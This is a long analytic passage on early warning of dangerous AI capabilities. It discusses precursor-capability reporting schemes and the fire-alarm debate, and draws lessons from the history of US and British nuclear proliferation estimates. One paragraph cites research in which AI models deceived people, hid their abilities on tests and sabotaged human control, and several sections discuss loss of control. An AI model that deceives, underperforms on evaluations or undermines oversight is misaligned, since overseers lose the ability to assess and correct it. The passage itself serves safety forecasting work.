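However the parts are combined, some abilities have to come before others. Pistillo and Stix, writing at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and related dangers, designed a warning scheme based on this order. A "precursory capability" is a smaller ability that a model needs to perform some more dangerous action. They place these abilities on a scale that runs towards a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Developers would report each precursor when their own tests first found it, before releasing the model. Government AI safety institutes would receive the reports, guard them more closely as the abilities approached the red line, and alert institutes in other countries.

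In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) proposed that AI companies write such precursors into their safety policies. Existing policies relied on vague thresholds, such as OpenAI's test of whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, which reasonable people could interpret differently. Precursors would be easier to test for. No standard list of them existed, so he suggested that companies draft one and that standards bodies then refine it.

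This definition covers only necessary precursors. Many advances usually come before a danger without being necessary for it, and an analyst should read the two kinds differently. If the base rate is still 2%, and every dangerous project needs a certain ability that 90% of harmless projects also have, finding that ability raises the probability of danger only to 2.2%, while its absence lowers it to zero. The earlier indicator, which was usual but not necessary, raised the probability to 7.5%, and its absence would lower it only to about 0.5%. The usual precursor is therefore better for raising suspicion, even though the necessary one is better for ruling danger out.

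It seems safer to define precursors by the job they do than by the technique. A month-long intrusion, for example, requires some way of keeping information for a month. A model with a long memory could do this, but so could a model that an engineer has set up to write notes to a file and read them back each morning. An analyst who assumed that long memory was necessary might overlook dangerous systems built from models without it.

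Even a full list of precursors wouldn't show how many of them, or which combination, would make a system dangerous. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) reviews studies in which AI models deceived people, hid their abilities on tests or sabotaged human control. It concludes that existing research hasn't settled which combination of behaviours would show that a system is approaching loss of control rather than failing one particular test.

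### Whether anyone would recognise the sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, thinks that no sign will ever settle the matter in time. His 2017 essay is about AGI, and its argument has roughly five premises:

1. To know how far away AGI is, people would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard they are to get. They are unlikely to know this until the puzzle is complete.
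2. Even inventors misjudge their own progress. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he helped to achieve it two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one.
3. The timing depends on the people who know most, so everybody outside the leading project has even less idea.
4. People can explain away any achievement short of AGI. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, the main lesson was that chess needed less general intelligence than some had thought.
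5. People hesitate to act on a disputed sign because they fear looking foolish.

For the last premise, Yudkowsky relies on a 1968 experiment by psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody reported it. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving is no longer embarrassing. He concludes that AGI will have no such alarm, and that people who wait for one will wait too long.

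Another reader's comment on the essay makes the first premise easier to examine. If someone rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1, the expected number of rolls remaining is always 20, even just before the last one. Waiting for a single unpredictable breakthrough would be like that. But if the danger needs three known breakthroughs, one after another, each with its own die, the expected wait starts at 60 rolls and falls to 40 and then 20 as the first two arrive. An analyst learns something from each breakthrough if they know that three are needed, but very little if they can't tell whether the total is three or thirty.

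So the premise is stronger for some dangers than for others. Security experts know a good deal about what an intruder in a power network has to do, and they can list the abilities AI still lacks without needing a theory of intelligence. There is no agreed list for general intelligence or for a system that escapes human control.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses a submersible accident to argue that researchers need a theory to interpret warning signs. According to *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, the tourism company OceanGate fitted its submersible, *Titan*, with sensors to measure the strain on its carbon-fibre hull. In January 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, warned that repeated dives could damage the hull and that monitoring wasn't enough, because the hull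 could fail within milliseconds. OceanGate fired him. On 15 July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang and the sensors recorded a permanent change in strain, but nobody at the company treated it as an emergency. *Titan* made several more dives before it imploded on 18 June 2023, killing everyone aboard. The supplement argues that OceanGate would have known which readings were dangerous if it had had a mature theory of such hulls, and that AI has no comparable theory.

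The example may prove less than it is meant to. The strain reading came eleven months before the accident, which left plenty of time to act. A rule set in advance, grounding the vessel after any permanent change in strain until someone had inspected the hull, could have saved the passengers without a full theory of carbon fibre. Such a rule might also have grounded a sound submersible, but that false alarm would have done little harm. AI is a harder case because people may not agree on which measurement corresponds to the strain reading, or know how to inspect the system after a warning.

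Nuclear weapons, by comparison, began with an identifiable discovery. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that they had split uranium atoms, and physicists soon knew they had to find out whether each split released enough neutrons to cause more. Fermi's doubts in 1939 show that the discovery didn't settle the matter at once. AI research has no obvious equivalent, after which everyone would know which experiment to watch. Governments may also learn of dangerous advances late. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, RAND vice president Mitre (2025) warned that a "wonder weapon" could emerge suddenly, such as a system able to cripple an enemy's computers in a first strike. He noted that governments aren't the ones developing the technology, and urged officials to plan for technological surprise and loss of control.

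### People can act without an alarm

Grace (2021) agrees in *Beyond Fire Alarms* that embarrassment makes people slow to react to danger, but disputes that they need an alarm to overcome it. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, a real fire alarm also rang, and the person surrounded by calm actors still didn't leave. In her account, people usually escape dangers through accumulating evidence, growing discussion, and a few individuals who speak up early and risk looking silly. Being watched slows this process but doesn't stop it. An alarm might still help by giving a nervous person something objective to point to.

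Grace admits that the process doesn't look clearly adequate for AI. Her evidence that alarms are rare and unreliable doesn't show that it is safe to do without them. Buildings have alarms because somebody paid for them, and people respond to them partly because they have practised. Officials would similarly need to rehearse their response to an agreed AI indicator.

Events since 2017 partly support both writers. Yudkowsky predicted that, even near the end, sceptics would point out that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and people still disagree about how close the danger is. But concern has grown without an alarm, as Grace would expect. VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *We're living in an AI twilight zone* that fears about AI were spreading rapidly while the technology remained "underwhelming in daily use".

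### Whether slow adoption leaves time

A more hopeful view is that AI will change the world slowly enough for people to notice and respond. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, an AI system might design a drug in days, but the clinical trials would still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but still "normal" technologies.

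The argument works best for dangers that depend on wide use. If a patchwork of agents becomes dangerous only after thousands of firms have connected to it, slow adoption could give years of warning. The argument is weaker for misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for hospitals and banks to reorganise. One group with one system may be enough, though some attacks would still need materials, skilled people or access to a building. Slow adoption gives little protection against a loss of control inside an AI company, which could happen before any customer has used the system.

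Kapoor and colleagues rely partly on slow adoption, but they also want society to become better at withstanding harm. They plan regular tests of whether AI can carry out AI research, partly to get early warning. Most existing tests use tasks with easily checked results, and Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. In their first trials, expert reviewers firmly rejected the AI agents' papers. If reviewers began to accept such papers, that would be a useful sign that AI systems were taking over more of the research, but a company with a stronger unreleased model might have passed that point months earlier.

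## How accurate nuclear proliferation estimates have been

Nuclear technology is also dual-use, since a reactor can power a city or make plutonium for a bomb. Since 1957, American intelligence agencies have written secret estimates of which countries would build nuclear weapons. The government has since released many of these estimates, so researchers can score a large number of them together. A large sample matters because, as Friedman points out, a general who predicts victory and then loses may just have been unlucky.

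### Fewer false alarms, but just as many misses

Miller (2022), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, examined close to 200 American judgements from 1957 to 1966 about whether particular countries wanted nuclear weapons or would seek them, usually within ten years. A judgement counted as correct if it gave above-even odds to something that happened in time, or below-even odds to something that didn't. Close to 80% were correct. About a fifth of the original judgements were not scored because words like "could" and "might" made them impossible to grade.

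Analysts were right 49% of the time in 1957 and 1958, but 87% of the time from 1960 onwards. The table compares the odds analysts gave for claims with how often those claims were true, using figures from Miller's online appendix.

| Odds given | True in 1957–58 | True in 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43% of 14 claims | 94% of 31 claims |
| 95% | 80% of 5 | 82% of 11 |
| 75% | 35% of 17 | 76% of 33 |
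| 20% | 0% of 3 | 16% of 25 |
| 0% | 0% of 1 | 9% of 35 |

Answering "no" to every question would have scored 58% in the 1950s, higher than the analysts scored. In the 1960s it would have scored 64%, well below the analysts' score.

Almost all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Calculations from the appendix's counts indicate that analysts wrongly predicted proliferation in 18 of 25 harmless cases in the 1950s, but in only 8 of 100 in the 1960s. They missed about the same share of real cases, 4 of 18 in the 1950s and 13 of 56 in the 1960s. A prediction of proliferation therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 in the 1950s, which made it nearly worthless, and almost 10 in the 1960s. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier example, the average harm per judgement fell by only about a quarter, a much less impressive improvement than the rise in accuracy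 from 49% to 87%.

The results by country need similar care. Analysts were right in 80% of their 20 judgements on West Germany, 80% of their 20 on Japan, and 67% of their 12 on Canada. They got 9 of 11 right on Israel, yet in January 1961 an American intelligence committee completed a post-mortem on the failure to detect Israel's weapons programme in time. They got one of three right on South Africa, but three judgements are too few to support a conclusion.

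Miller thinks the analysts learned from their early failures. *Predicting Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Schneider, 2020) describes how this may have happened. Internal reviewers of the 1958 estimate complained of thin reporting on the politics of nuclear decisions, and the State Department then asked its missions abroad for more. Accuracy improved most for countries that officials had marked as intelligence targets that year. The average error score for those countries fell from 0.520 to 0.065 on the scale described earlier, where 0 is perfect.

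Other explanations fit less well. Accuracy had already risen by 1960, before President Kennedy took office and made proliferation a priority. America's new spy satellites mainly covered countries such as China and India, while the estimates improved most for allies in Europe and for Japan. This limits the lesson, because the Americans had troops, diplomats and friends in those allied countries and could learn a good deal by asking. An analyst studying an AI company might learn as quickly with contacts inside it, but probably not by relying on its press releases.

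### The same estimates, scored differently

Schneider graded whole documents instead of single judgements and came to a more negative conclusion about their accuracy. Of 12 American estimates from 1957 to 1991, eight strongly overestimated the number of states that would pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, three slightly underestimated the number, and one didn't lean either way overall. None got every country right.

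The two methods' results differ most clearly for 1974. Miller scored an estimate from that year as 89% correct, while Schneider found that American analysts consistently overpredicted from the mid-1970s onwards. Both can be right, because they measure different things. If analysts assess ten countries, correctly predict that eight will not build a bomb and wrongly predict that the other two will, their estimate is 80% correct by Miller's method and an overestimate by Schneider's.

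Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount's *Misestimation* (2014) also found that overestimation was the rule, according to Schneider. An earlier conference paper, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covered 16 of the 25 states that had apparently tried to develop nuclear weapons. Koch's *Weapons grade* reported in 2010 that Montgomery had found overestimates in nine of 16 cases. Because a sample like this leaves out countries that never tried, it mostly measures whether analysts exaggerated the progress of real programmes, and it can't give the rate of false alarms about harmless ones.

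The conference paper mainly blamed policy, but also culture, organisation and institutions. Montgomery's example was North Korea. American warnings about a uranium programme there grew more ominous as relations worsened in the early 2000s, and in 2010 he thought the evidence for it dubious. That November, North Korea showed visiting Americans a uranium enrichment plant. This shows that judgements of an estimate's accuracy can change years later, though it doesn't prove that the earlier warnings were sound. Warnings that track policy also aren't always distorted by it, since both may be responses to the same evidence.

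Schneider instead attributes the overestimates to analysts relying on what a government could build when they lacked good evidence of what it wanted. Between 40 and 50 states have had the industry and expertise to pursue nuclear weapons, but only ten have acquired them, so capability alone is a poor predictor of which states will acquire them. In *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, Lavoy (2004) recounts Kennedy's warning in March 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. In an estimate that June, intelligence analysts judged that eight countries besides France had the resources to develop one within a decade, but that probably only China had started a weapons programme.

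Alexander Bollfrass reached nearly the opposite conclusion about which way analysts err. Writing in Good Authority about his archival work, he calculated that American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, and that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. His work covered the tracking of existing programmes as well as predictions, which helps to explain the high accuracy but doesn't obviously explain why underestimates were more common. A general claim that intelligence agencies exaggerate is therefore not enough reason to correct an AI estimate up or down.

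### India's test and the six months' warning

*Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* (Bollfrass, 2021) compared American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. Bollfrass picked these countries because their programmes were ambiguous and looked alike in several ways, though only India built an arsenal. He scored only complete analyses that an agency or government body had issued collectively for senior decision-makers, which excluded most day-to-day reporting.

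In 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee promised policymakers six months' warning of an Indian test in the atmosphere, and longer for a full-scale underground one. The committee added that if India only wanted to show it could set off a device, it could do so at short notice and probably hide the preparations for some time. Britain had given no warning when India exploded a device underground in May 1974 and called it peaceful.

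Bollfrass accepts that India's test arguably fell under the caveat. The promise was still bad, because it reassured people about the kind of test the committee expected, and India chose a different kind. A list of AI indicators could fail in the same way if it assumed that a dangerous system would come from one very large training run, but someone built one by combining existing models.

Another British report, from 1969, predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India's test came five years and four months later, so the prediction is scored as literally correct, but by only four months.

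American analysts did no better on timing. In August 1972 they gave roughly even odds that India would test within several years and label the explosion peaceful. This was a good forecast, but they then followed the question less closely. Their post-mortem found that analysts had paid little attention to the few reports that pointed to India's intentions. Collectors had generally assumed that others were responsible for finding hard evidence.

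Both governments had also assumed that India wouldn't use plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had said openly that a peaceful underground explosion would not break the supply agreements. British analysts once considered that India might evade the controls on its Canadian reactors, but cut that judgement from their report before sharing it with their allies.

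Bollfrass found that clear overestimates were a minority, and that expectations of an arms race contributed to some of them. Days after China's first nuclear test in October 1964, American analysts wrote that India could have about a dozen weapons by 1970. India took roughly two decades longer. Analysts' preoccupation with China later led to underestimates too, because they thought India would hold back unless the Chinese threat grew. Argentina's rivalry with Brazil produced no similar pattern in the estimates, so the evidence for an arms-race effect comes from one country.

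States' attitudes to treaties were a useful clue. India's refusal to join the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, rightly kept analysts interested. Argentina also refused, mainly out of nationalism, but never built a bomb. A refusal is a reason to investigate a state further, but it isn't enough to conclude that the state is seeking a bomb. Similarly, an AI company that won't let outsiders test its models might deserve closer attention.

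More information about reactors and plants helped analysts describe them. West Germany, which sold Argentina its first power reactor, knew a lot about the country's capabilities despite having the weakest intelligence collection of the three. More information about intentions didn't reliably improve judgements about them. Sometimes there may have been no settled intention to find, because leaders can put off choosing between peaceful and military aims until very late, as Schneider notes. American and British analysts correctly doubted that Argentina was pursuing a bomb, even though their assessments before 1983 didn't mention the uranium enrichment plant it was secretly building.

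### Inspectors and undeclared sites

International inspections offer a separate test of what people can detect. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the declared sites. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no case of a state trying to divert enough material for a bomb from a facility under the treaty's standard inspections. Instead, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities, which the inspectors failed to notice.

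The standard inspections weren't designed to find secret sites. Some experts think the negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find them and share what they knew. The inspection agency does its own analysis, but most leads on undeclared sites now come from national intelligence, and Baker concludes that nothing else could replace it.

After Iraq came close to a bomb, the agency negotiated a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit many more places. The agreement has had no known major failure, but it has hardly been tested, because Baker counts only Iran as pursuing nuclear weapons while applying it. Inspectors detected undeclared activity there. For 2021, the agency was still evaluating whether undeclared activity existed in 60 of the 132 states with the stronger agreement.

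Baker admits that the public wouldn't know about a programme that stayed secret, though states often want others to know they have the bomb. Similarly, if a law required AI companies to declare their large data centres, inspectors might learn a great deal about those and nothing about undeclared ones, unless intelligence agencies or whistleblowers told them where to look.

### Judging intentions over ten years

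These scores mostly measure judgements about what governments intended. Bollfrass found that analysts usually described current capabilities accurately but misjudged where a programme was heading. This finding is mildly encouraging for AI, where capability matters more than intent. But nuclear capability depends on things people can measure. Inspectors use a working figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium for one bomb (critics think less would do), while there is no agreed figure for how much memory or planning makes an AI system dangerous.

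A ten-year window is also generous, because an analyst who expected a weapons programme at any time in the decade was counted as correct whether it began in year two or year nine. In Miller's regression, analysts who gave a more specific time frame were about 34 percentage points less likely to be right, other things being equal. A warning about AI might need to be right to within a year, or even a few months.

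The 20 judgements about Japan are largely one question asked again every year or two, so there are fewer independent cases than there appear to be. The repetition let analysts see their mistakes and try again. AI analysts could get similar practice by forecasting lesser events, such as whether a system will complete a week-long project within six months, and scoring their forecasts. The scores would measure only how well they predict precursors to catastrophes, not the catastrophes themselves.

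Sokolski (2019) argues that a lack of timely intelligence is rarely why governments fail to act against proliferation. When officials do act, they do not always follow the most accurate forecast. In 1965 a committee advising President Johnson predicted that proliferation would become unstoppable if India and Japan built bombs in response to China's. The CIA had given the committee a much less alarming forecast that proved more accurate, although it wrongly judged that Israel had probably decided against building a bomb. Johnson eventually followed the committee, and Schneider credits its alarming forecast with helping to bring about the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

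## What analysts read right and wrong in nuclear programmes

Accuracy rates measure how often analysts misjudged nuclear programmes, and six cases help to explain why. In each, part of a possible weapons programme was visible, and analysts had to notice it and work out what it was for.

A bomb needs either plutonium, which forms in the uranium fuel of a reactor, or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, and enriching it raises the share of a lighter form, uranium-235, which can sustain the explosion. An *acquisition path* is a sequence of technical steps a state could take to obtain material for a nuclear weapon. There are several such paths, and analysts made some of their worst mistakes by watching the wrong one.

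### The Soviet Union: calcium and the missing uranium

In December 1946 a chemical engineer from a factory at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, told the Americans that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day and that trucks were taking it away for shipment to the Soviet Union. Calcium can turn uranium compounds into the metal that reactors use. *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* describes how Lowenhaupt and his fellow intelligence officers checked whether the calcium might have another purpose.

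Analysts carefully compared the Soviet demand for calcium from the Bitterfeld factory with ordinary uses of the metal. The Soviets wanted 30 tons a month, distilled to a purity no ordinary customer needed. During the war, the factory had made about 5 tons of less pure calcium a month for radio tubes, and about 20 tons of calcium alloys for railway bearings. American industry outside the atomic programme used only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. By late 1947 a laboratory in Iowa had tested samples and found them good enough for American reactors. A source inside the factory supplied papers showing that three rail cars of calcium had left for Elektrostal, a town near Moscow where German scientists were making uranium metal.

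The calcium was excellent evidence that the Soviets were building reactors, since it would have been far less likely otherwise. In June 1947 the analysts wrote that it seemed to point to two large reactors for making plutonium. But they argued that the Soviets didn't have enough uranium for a project of that size, and concluded that the programme was going badly.

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that the calcium was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. Analysts thought the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide available, less than nine months' supply at that rate, and another 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves. Either the Soviets were making far more calcium than they could use, or they had more uranium than the analysts thought. The analysts trusted their uranium figures, which came from prewar geological surveys. But the Soviets were mining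 deposits in the Ural Mountains that Western analysts had no direct evidence of. The ore was poor by American standards, but usable.

US analysts' forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb got worse over time. In October 1946 they expected it between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they doubted that it could be ready before 1953. In the summer of 1948, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* acknowledged that they had underestimated Soviet uranium reserves and raised the estimate of how many bombs the Soviets could make, but still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first. The Soviets tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. Three weeks later, and three days before President Truman announced the test, CIA analysts repeated the 1953 date in another paper, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents.

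American analysts also drew the wrong conclusion from Soviet heavy water production. A reactor that makes plutonium from natural uranium needs a material to slow down its neutrons, usually heavy water or very pure graphite. The analysts knew that the Soviets were producing heavy water on a large scale, and in one assessment they reasoned that heavy water reactors couldn't supply enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. They didn't rule out a graphite reactor, but they hadn't heard even weak rumours of suitable graphite. As the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains, the Soviets had chosen a graphite reactor to make plutonium for their first bomb because it was quicker.

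General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime project that built the American bomb, expected the Soviets to need twenty years to build one. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, traces this to Groves's talks with American industrialists in 1945. The president of DuPont thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant like the American one, even with the basic plans. The vice president of Union Carbide thought they would need at least ten years for one type of enrichment plant. The DuPont estimate was fairly close, since four years from that conversation was mid-1949. Groves believed the more pessimistic accounts of Soviet industry, and his own estimate was longer than either executive's.

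Houghton calls the mistake mirror-imaging, meaning that Groves assumed the Soviets would do everything as the Americans had. But the Soviets had spies in the American project and German scientists working for them. They also already knew that a bomb would work, while the Americans had to find that out themselves.

Historians disagree about the deeper cause. Lowenhaupt blamed his own side's "hubris". Steury adds that the CIA's analysts wrote about 80 estimates from 1946 to 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb. In *The Nuclear Spies*, Houghton blames the break-up of a centralised wartime intelligence service, but Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues question this in *Book Review Roundtable*. They point out that the Americans became sure Germany had no bomb only after they invaded and reached its scientists and laboratories. They also think the postwar government shut out scientists who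 might have challenged Groves. Poor organisation doesn't easily explain the calcium case, in which the analysts had the right evidence and understood it.

### China: the right test site and the wrong fuel

In late August 1964, American analysts concluded from new overhead photographs that China was preparing a nuclear test site at Lop Nur, in its western desert, and that the site could be ready in about two months. They still thought a test was unlikely before the end of the year, because they didn't believe China had enough material for a bomb. They expected that material to be plutonium. They knew of a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou, but thought it was years from producing material usable in a bomb.

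China exploded its first device on 16 October, seven weeks after the estimate. Debris showed that it had used uranium-235. The analysts had read the site almost perfectly but set that evidence aside because they were mistaken about the fuel. Officials seem to have given the site more weight. In late September, Secretary of State Dean Rusk said publicly that China might test soon.

A test site is useful evidence because a state needs one whichever fuel it has chosen, but the site appears late. Seven weeks' warning was enough to prepare a public statement, but probably not to stop the test.

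### Iraq before 1991: a method nobody else wanted

In November 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, American agencies judged that it was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They had seen no formal, coordinated weapons programme. After the war they learned from defectors and international inspectors that Iraq had been trying several ways of enriching uranium and was much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected.

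One of these was electromagnetic separation, which sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, where the lighter atoms curve more sharply and land in a separate collector. The Americans had used the method during the Second World War, then dropped it because it was slow and used huge amounts of electricity. Western analysts were looking for more modern methods, partly because they assumed no one would go back to this one. Electromagnetic separation also needed fewer controlled imports than centrifuges, so export officials had less to notice.

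An old method can be a sensible choice for a newcomer. Houghton reports that in 1945 the president of Westinghouse thought the Soviets, with German help, could have a pilot electromagnetic plant in nine months and a full one in about three years. Union Carbide estimated that they would need at least ten years for gaseous diffusion, which the Americans later preferred. A rich country producing thousands of bombs has good reason to care about the electricity bill, but a government that wants one or two may care more about whether its engineers can build the machine.

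### Iraq, 2001 to 2003: the aluminium tubes

Ten years later the same agencies made the opposite mistake. In 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. Iraq had worked on gas centrifuges before 1991, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a fast rotor. The CIA concluded that the tubes were most likely meant for centrifuge rotors and were "compelling evidence" of a revived nuclear programme. American agencies adopted this view in a joint estimate in October 2002, although analysts at the Department of Energy and the State Department thought the tubes were for rockets.

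The tubes were for rockets. After the 2003 invasion, a team that searched Iraq found no sign that the country had tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons programme after 1991. It found no drawings for a centrifuge with a rotor the size of the tubes, and no purchases of the other parts one would need, such as end caps, magnetic bearings and vacuum casings. A presidential commission chaired by former senator Charles Robb and Judge Laurence Silberman told President Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgements about Iraq's weapons, the Arms Control Association reported.

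The commission mainly criticised analysts for not properly examining the innocent explanation, that the tubes were for rockets. Army specialists thought this very unlikely, but they didn't know the dimensions of the rockets Iraq already had. Those rockets used tubes of the same alloy and exactly the same size, as Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Iraq had copied the rocket from an Italian one, but when a CIA officer suggested getting the Italian specifications, the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

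The tubes were less suited to centrifuges. Tests at an American laboratory showed that centrifuges made from them could enrich uranium, but Iraq's earlier centrifuge design had been four or five times as productive. Iraq would have needed at least 10,000 such centrifuges to make enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year. Its engineers would also have had to alter the tubes substantially, which made it odd that Iraq had demanded such exact dimensions.

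The analysts had asked how likely Iraq was to want the tubes if it was building centrifuges, but hardly asked how likely it was to want them if it wasn't. A country making these rockets would want these tubes whether or not it also had a nuclear programme, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1, and perhaps below it. Lowenhaupt's group had examined the alternative explanations well in 1947, when it surveyed every ordinary use of calcium it could find.

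Once the CIA had decided that Iraq's tubes were for centrifuges, its analysts could treat almost any evidence as support. When evidence pointed to rockets, they called it an Iraqi cover story. The joint estimate cited a price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign that the purchase was a high priority, but an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for a similar tube with less exact dimensions. The Department of Energy was right about the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. It relied on reports that Iraq was seeking magnets, balancing machines and African uranium, none of which showed that Iraq was assembling anything.

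British analysts were more careful and wrote that they had no definitive intelligence linking the tubes to a nuclear programme. But the government's public dossier of September 2002 left out how much re-engineering the tubes would need. A British inquiry concluded that this omission made the nuclear explanation look stronger than it was.

Analysts had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991, and their fear of being surprised again probably made the false alarm of 2002 more likely. The commission found no case in which political pressure had changed an analyst's judgement, though the analysts worked in a government that was preparing for war.

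### Libya: the right parts in the wrong hands

The agencies did much better with Libya. A. Q. Khan, who had run Pakistan's enrichment programme, was selling centrifuge technology abroad. By April 2000 British analysts had linked his network to a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya. British and American officers spent the next few years identifying its suppliers, shippers and banks. In October 2003 they had the ship *BBC China* diverted to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Two months later Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear programme, and inspectors confirmed most of what the agencies had believed about the equipment.

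The agencies knew who was selling the parts and what else the customer was buying, so they didn't have to guess the parts' purpose from their size and alloy. The British inquiry also credited a small team that had worked on Khan for years, and an early decision that the agencies would share all their information, however sensitive.

Analysts were less successful at judging what Libya could do with its purchases. In 1999 they thought it might have a weapon by 2015, and in 2001, after learning of the foreign help, they changed this to as early as 2007. The inspections showed that 2007 had been unrealistic, because Libya was struggling to make the equipment work. The Robb-Silberman commission thought analysts had confused buying parts with being able to use them. It suggested that they had overrated the importance of purchases because they received so many reports about them.

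The agencies also deliberately gave up some of their warning time by delaying the breakup of the network to learn more about its customers. By January 2003 the British were worried about how much progress Libya might make in the meantime. The delay worked out well, partly because the Libyans made slow progress.

### Syria: a reactor behind false walls

By about 2005, American analysts suspected that Syria and North Korea were working together on something in eastern Syria, and satellite images showed a large unexplained building near the Euphrates. The building was a reactor, similar to the one North Korea used to make plutonium. The Syrians had hidden its distinctive shape behind extra walls and a false roof, and it had none of the visible defences that might have drawn attention to it.

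Analysts became confident that the building in Syria was a reactor only in 2007, when they obtained photographs from inside it. Israel bombed it that September, before it had started operating. American officials were then sure it had been a reactor, but they had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they hadn't found a plant for extracting plutonium from the fuel. Five years after the error over Iraq's aluminium tubes, they were treating a missing part of the programme as a reason for doubt. The caution was reasonable, though a government that waited for proof of every step might not have acted until the reactor was running.

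### Kemp's case against watching components

Some components may no longer be worth watching, because almost any state can make them. The nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp has argued this about the gas centrifuge. In *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (2009), he recounts that the United States led centrifuge design at first, then abandoned it during the wartime bomb project while the technology was still immature. Europeans stayed interested, and twenty years later the centrifuge had become a much easier way to enrich uranium than the method the Americans had chosen.

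*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp's 2014 comparison of diffusion and centrifuge plants. The American wartime diffusion plant covered 44 acres, employed 12,000 people at its peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a centrifuge plant able to make enough uranium for one bomb a year would have fitted in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator.

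*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) concludes that nearly all states could build basic centrifuges without foreign help or any material that export controls could stop. Its evidence includes the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries. *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* (Peter Jenkins, LobeLog) reports that 13 of the 20 built enrichment plants without outside help. Such plants are also easy to hide. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) notes that Iran's centrifuge programme ran in secret for more than 15 years before people outside government exposed it in 2002.

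If Kemp is right, the success in Libya is less encouraging than it looks. Libya was caught because it bought its centrifuges from a network that spies had already infiltrated. A state that made its own from ordinary materials could not be caught that way. Analysts are more likely to find out about states that buy, so the known cases may make procurement intelligence look more effective than it is.

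Kemp's argument has limits. Jenkins points out that export controls can still slow a programme, and a delay may give analysts more time to find it. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that one remaining difficulty is knowing how to run a research and development programme. Libya couldn't do it, and Iraq possibly couldn't either. Most countries with the technology have chosen not to build a bomb, so he wants governments to pay more attention to why states want one.

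That remedy suits AI poorly. A few dozen governments might want a bomb, and diplomats can study each of them, but far more people could misuse an AI system, and a loss of control requires no bad motive. His diagnosis fits AI better. Published AI methods are available to almost anyone from the start, so analysts learn little from knowing that a group has them. The difficulty of running a research programme may still hold back weaker groups, but automating AI research could weaken that barrier too.

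### Abandoned methods

Analysts of AI could easily repeat the mistake nuclear analysts made with Iraq's magnets, which was to dismiss a technology because it was out of favour. Many researchers dismissed neural networks, on which today's models are built, for long periods before about 2012. An analyst who had done the same would have missed the main line of progress.

The comparison with AI is weaker in two respects. Physics allows only a limited number of ways to make bomb material, so nuclear analysts can list them all, including the ones that other countries gave up. International inspectors later did this in a catalogue called the Physical Model. Nobody can write a complete list of ways to give an AI system a long memory. However, researchers can often retry an abandoned AI method on modern computers in a few weeks, whereas testing an old enrichment method properly means building much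 of a plant. A government could pay a small team to retry abandoned AI methods regularly.

### Existing beliefs

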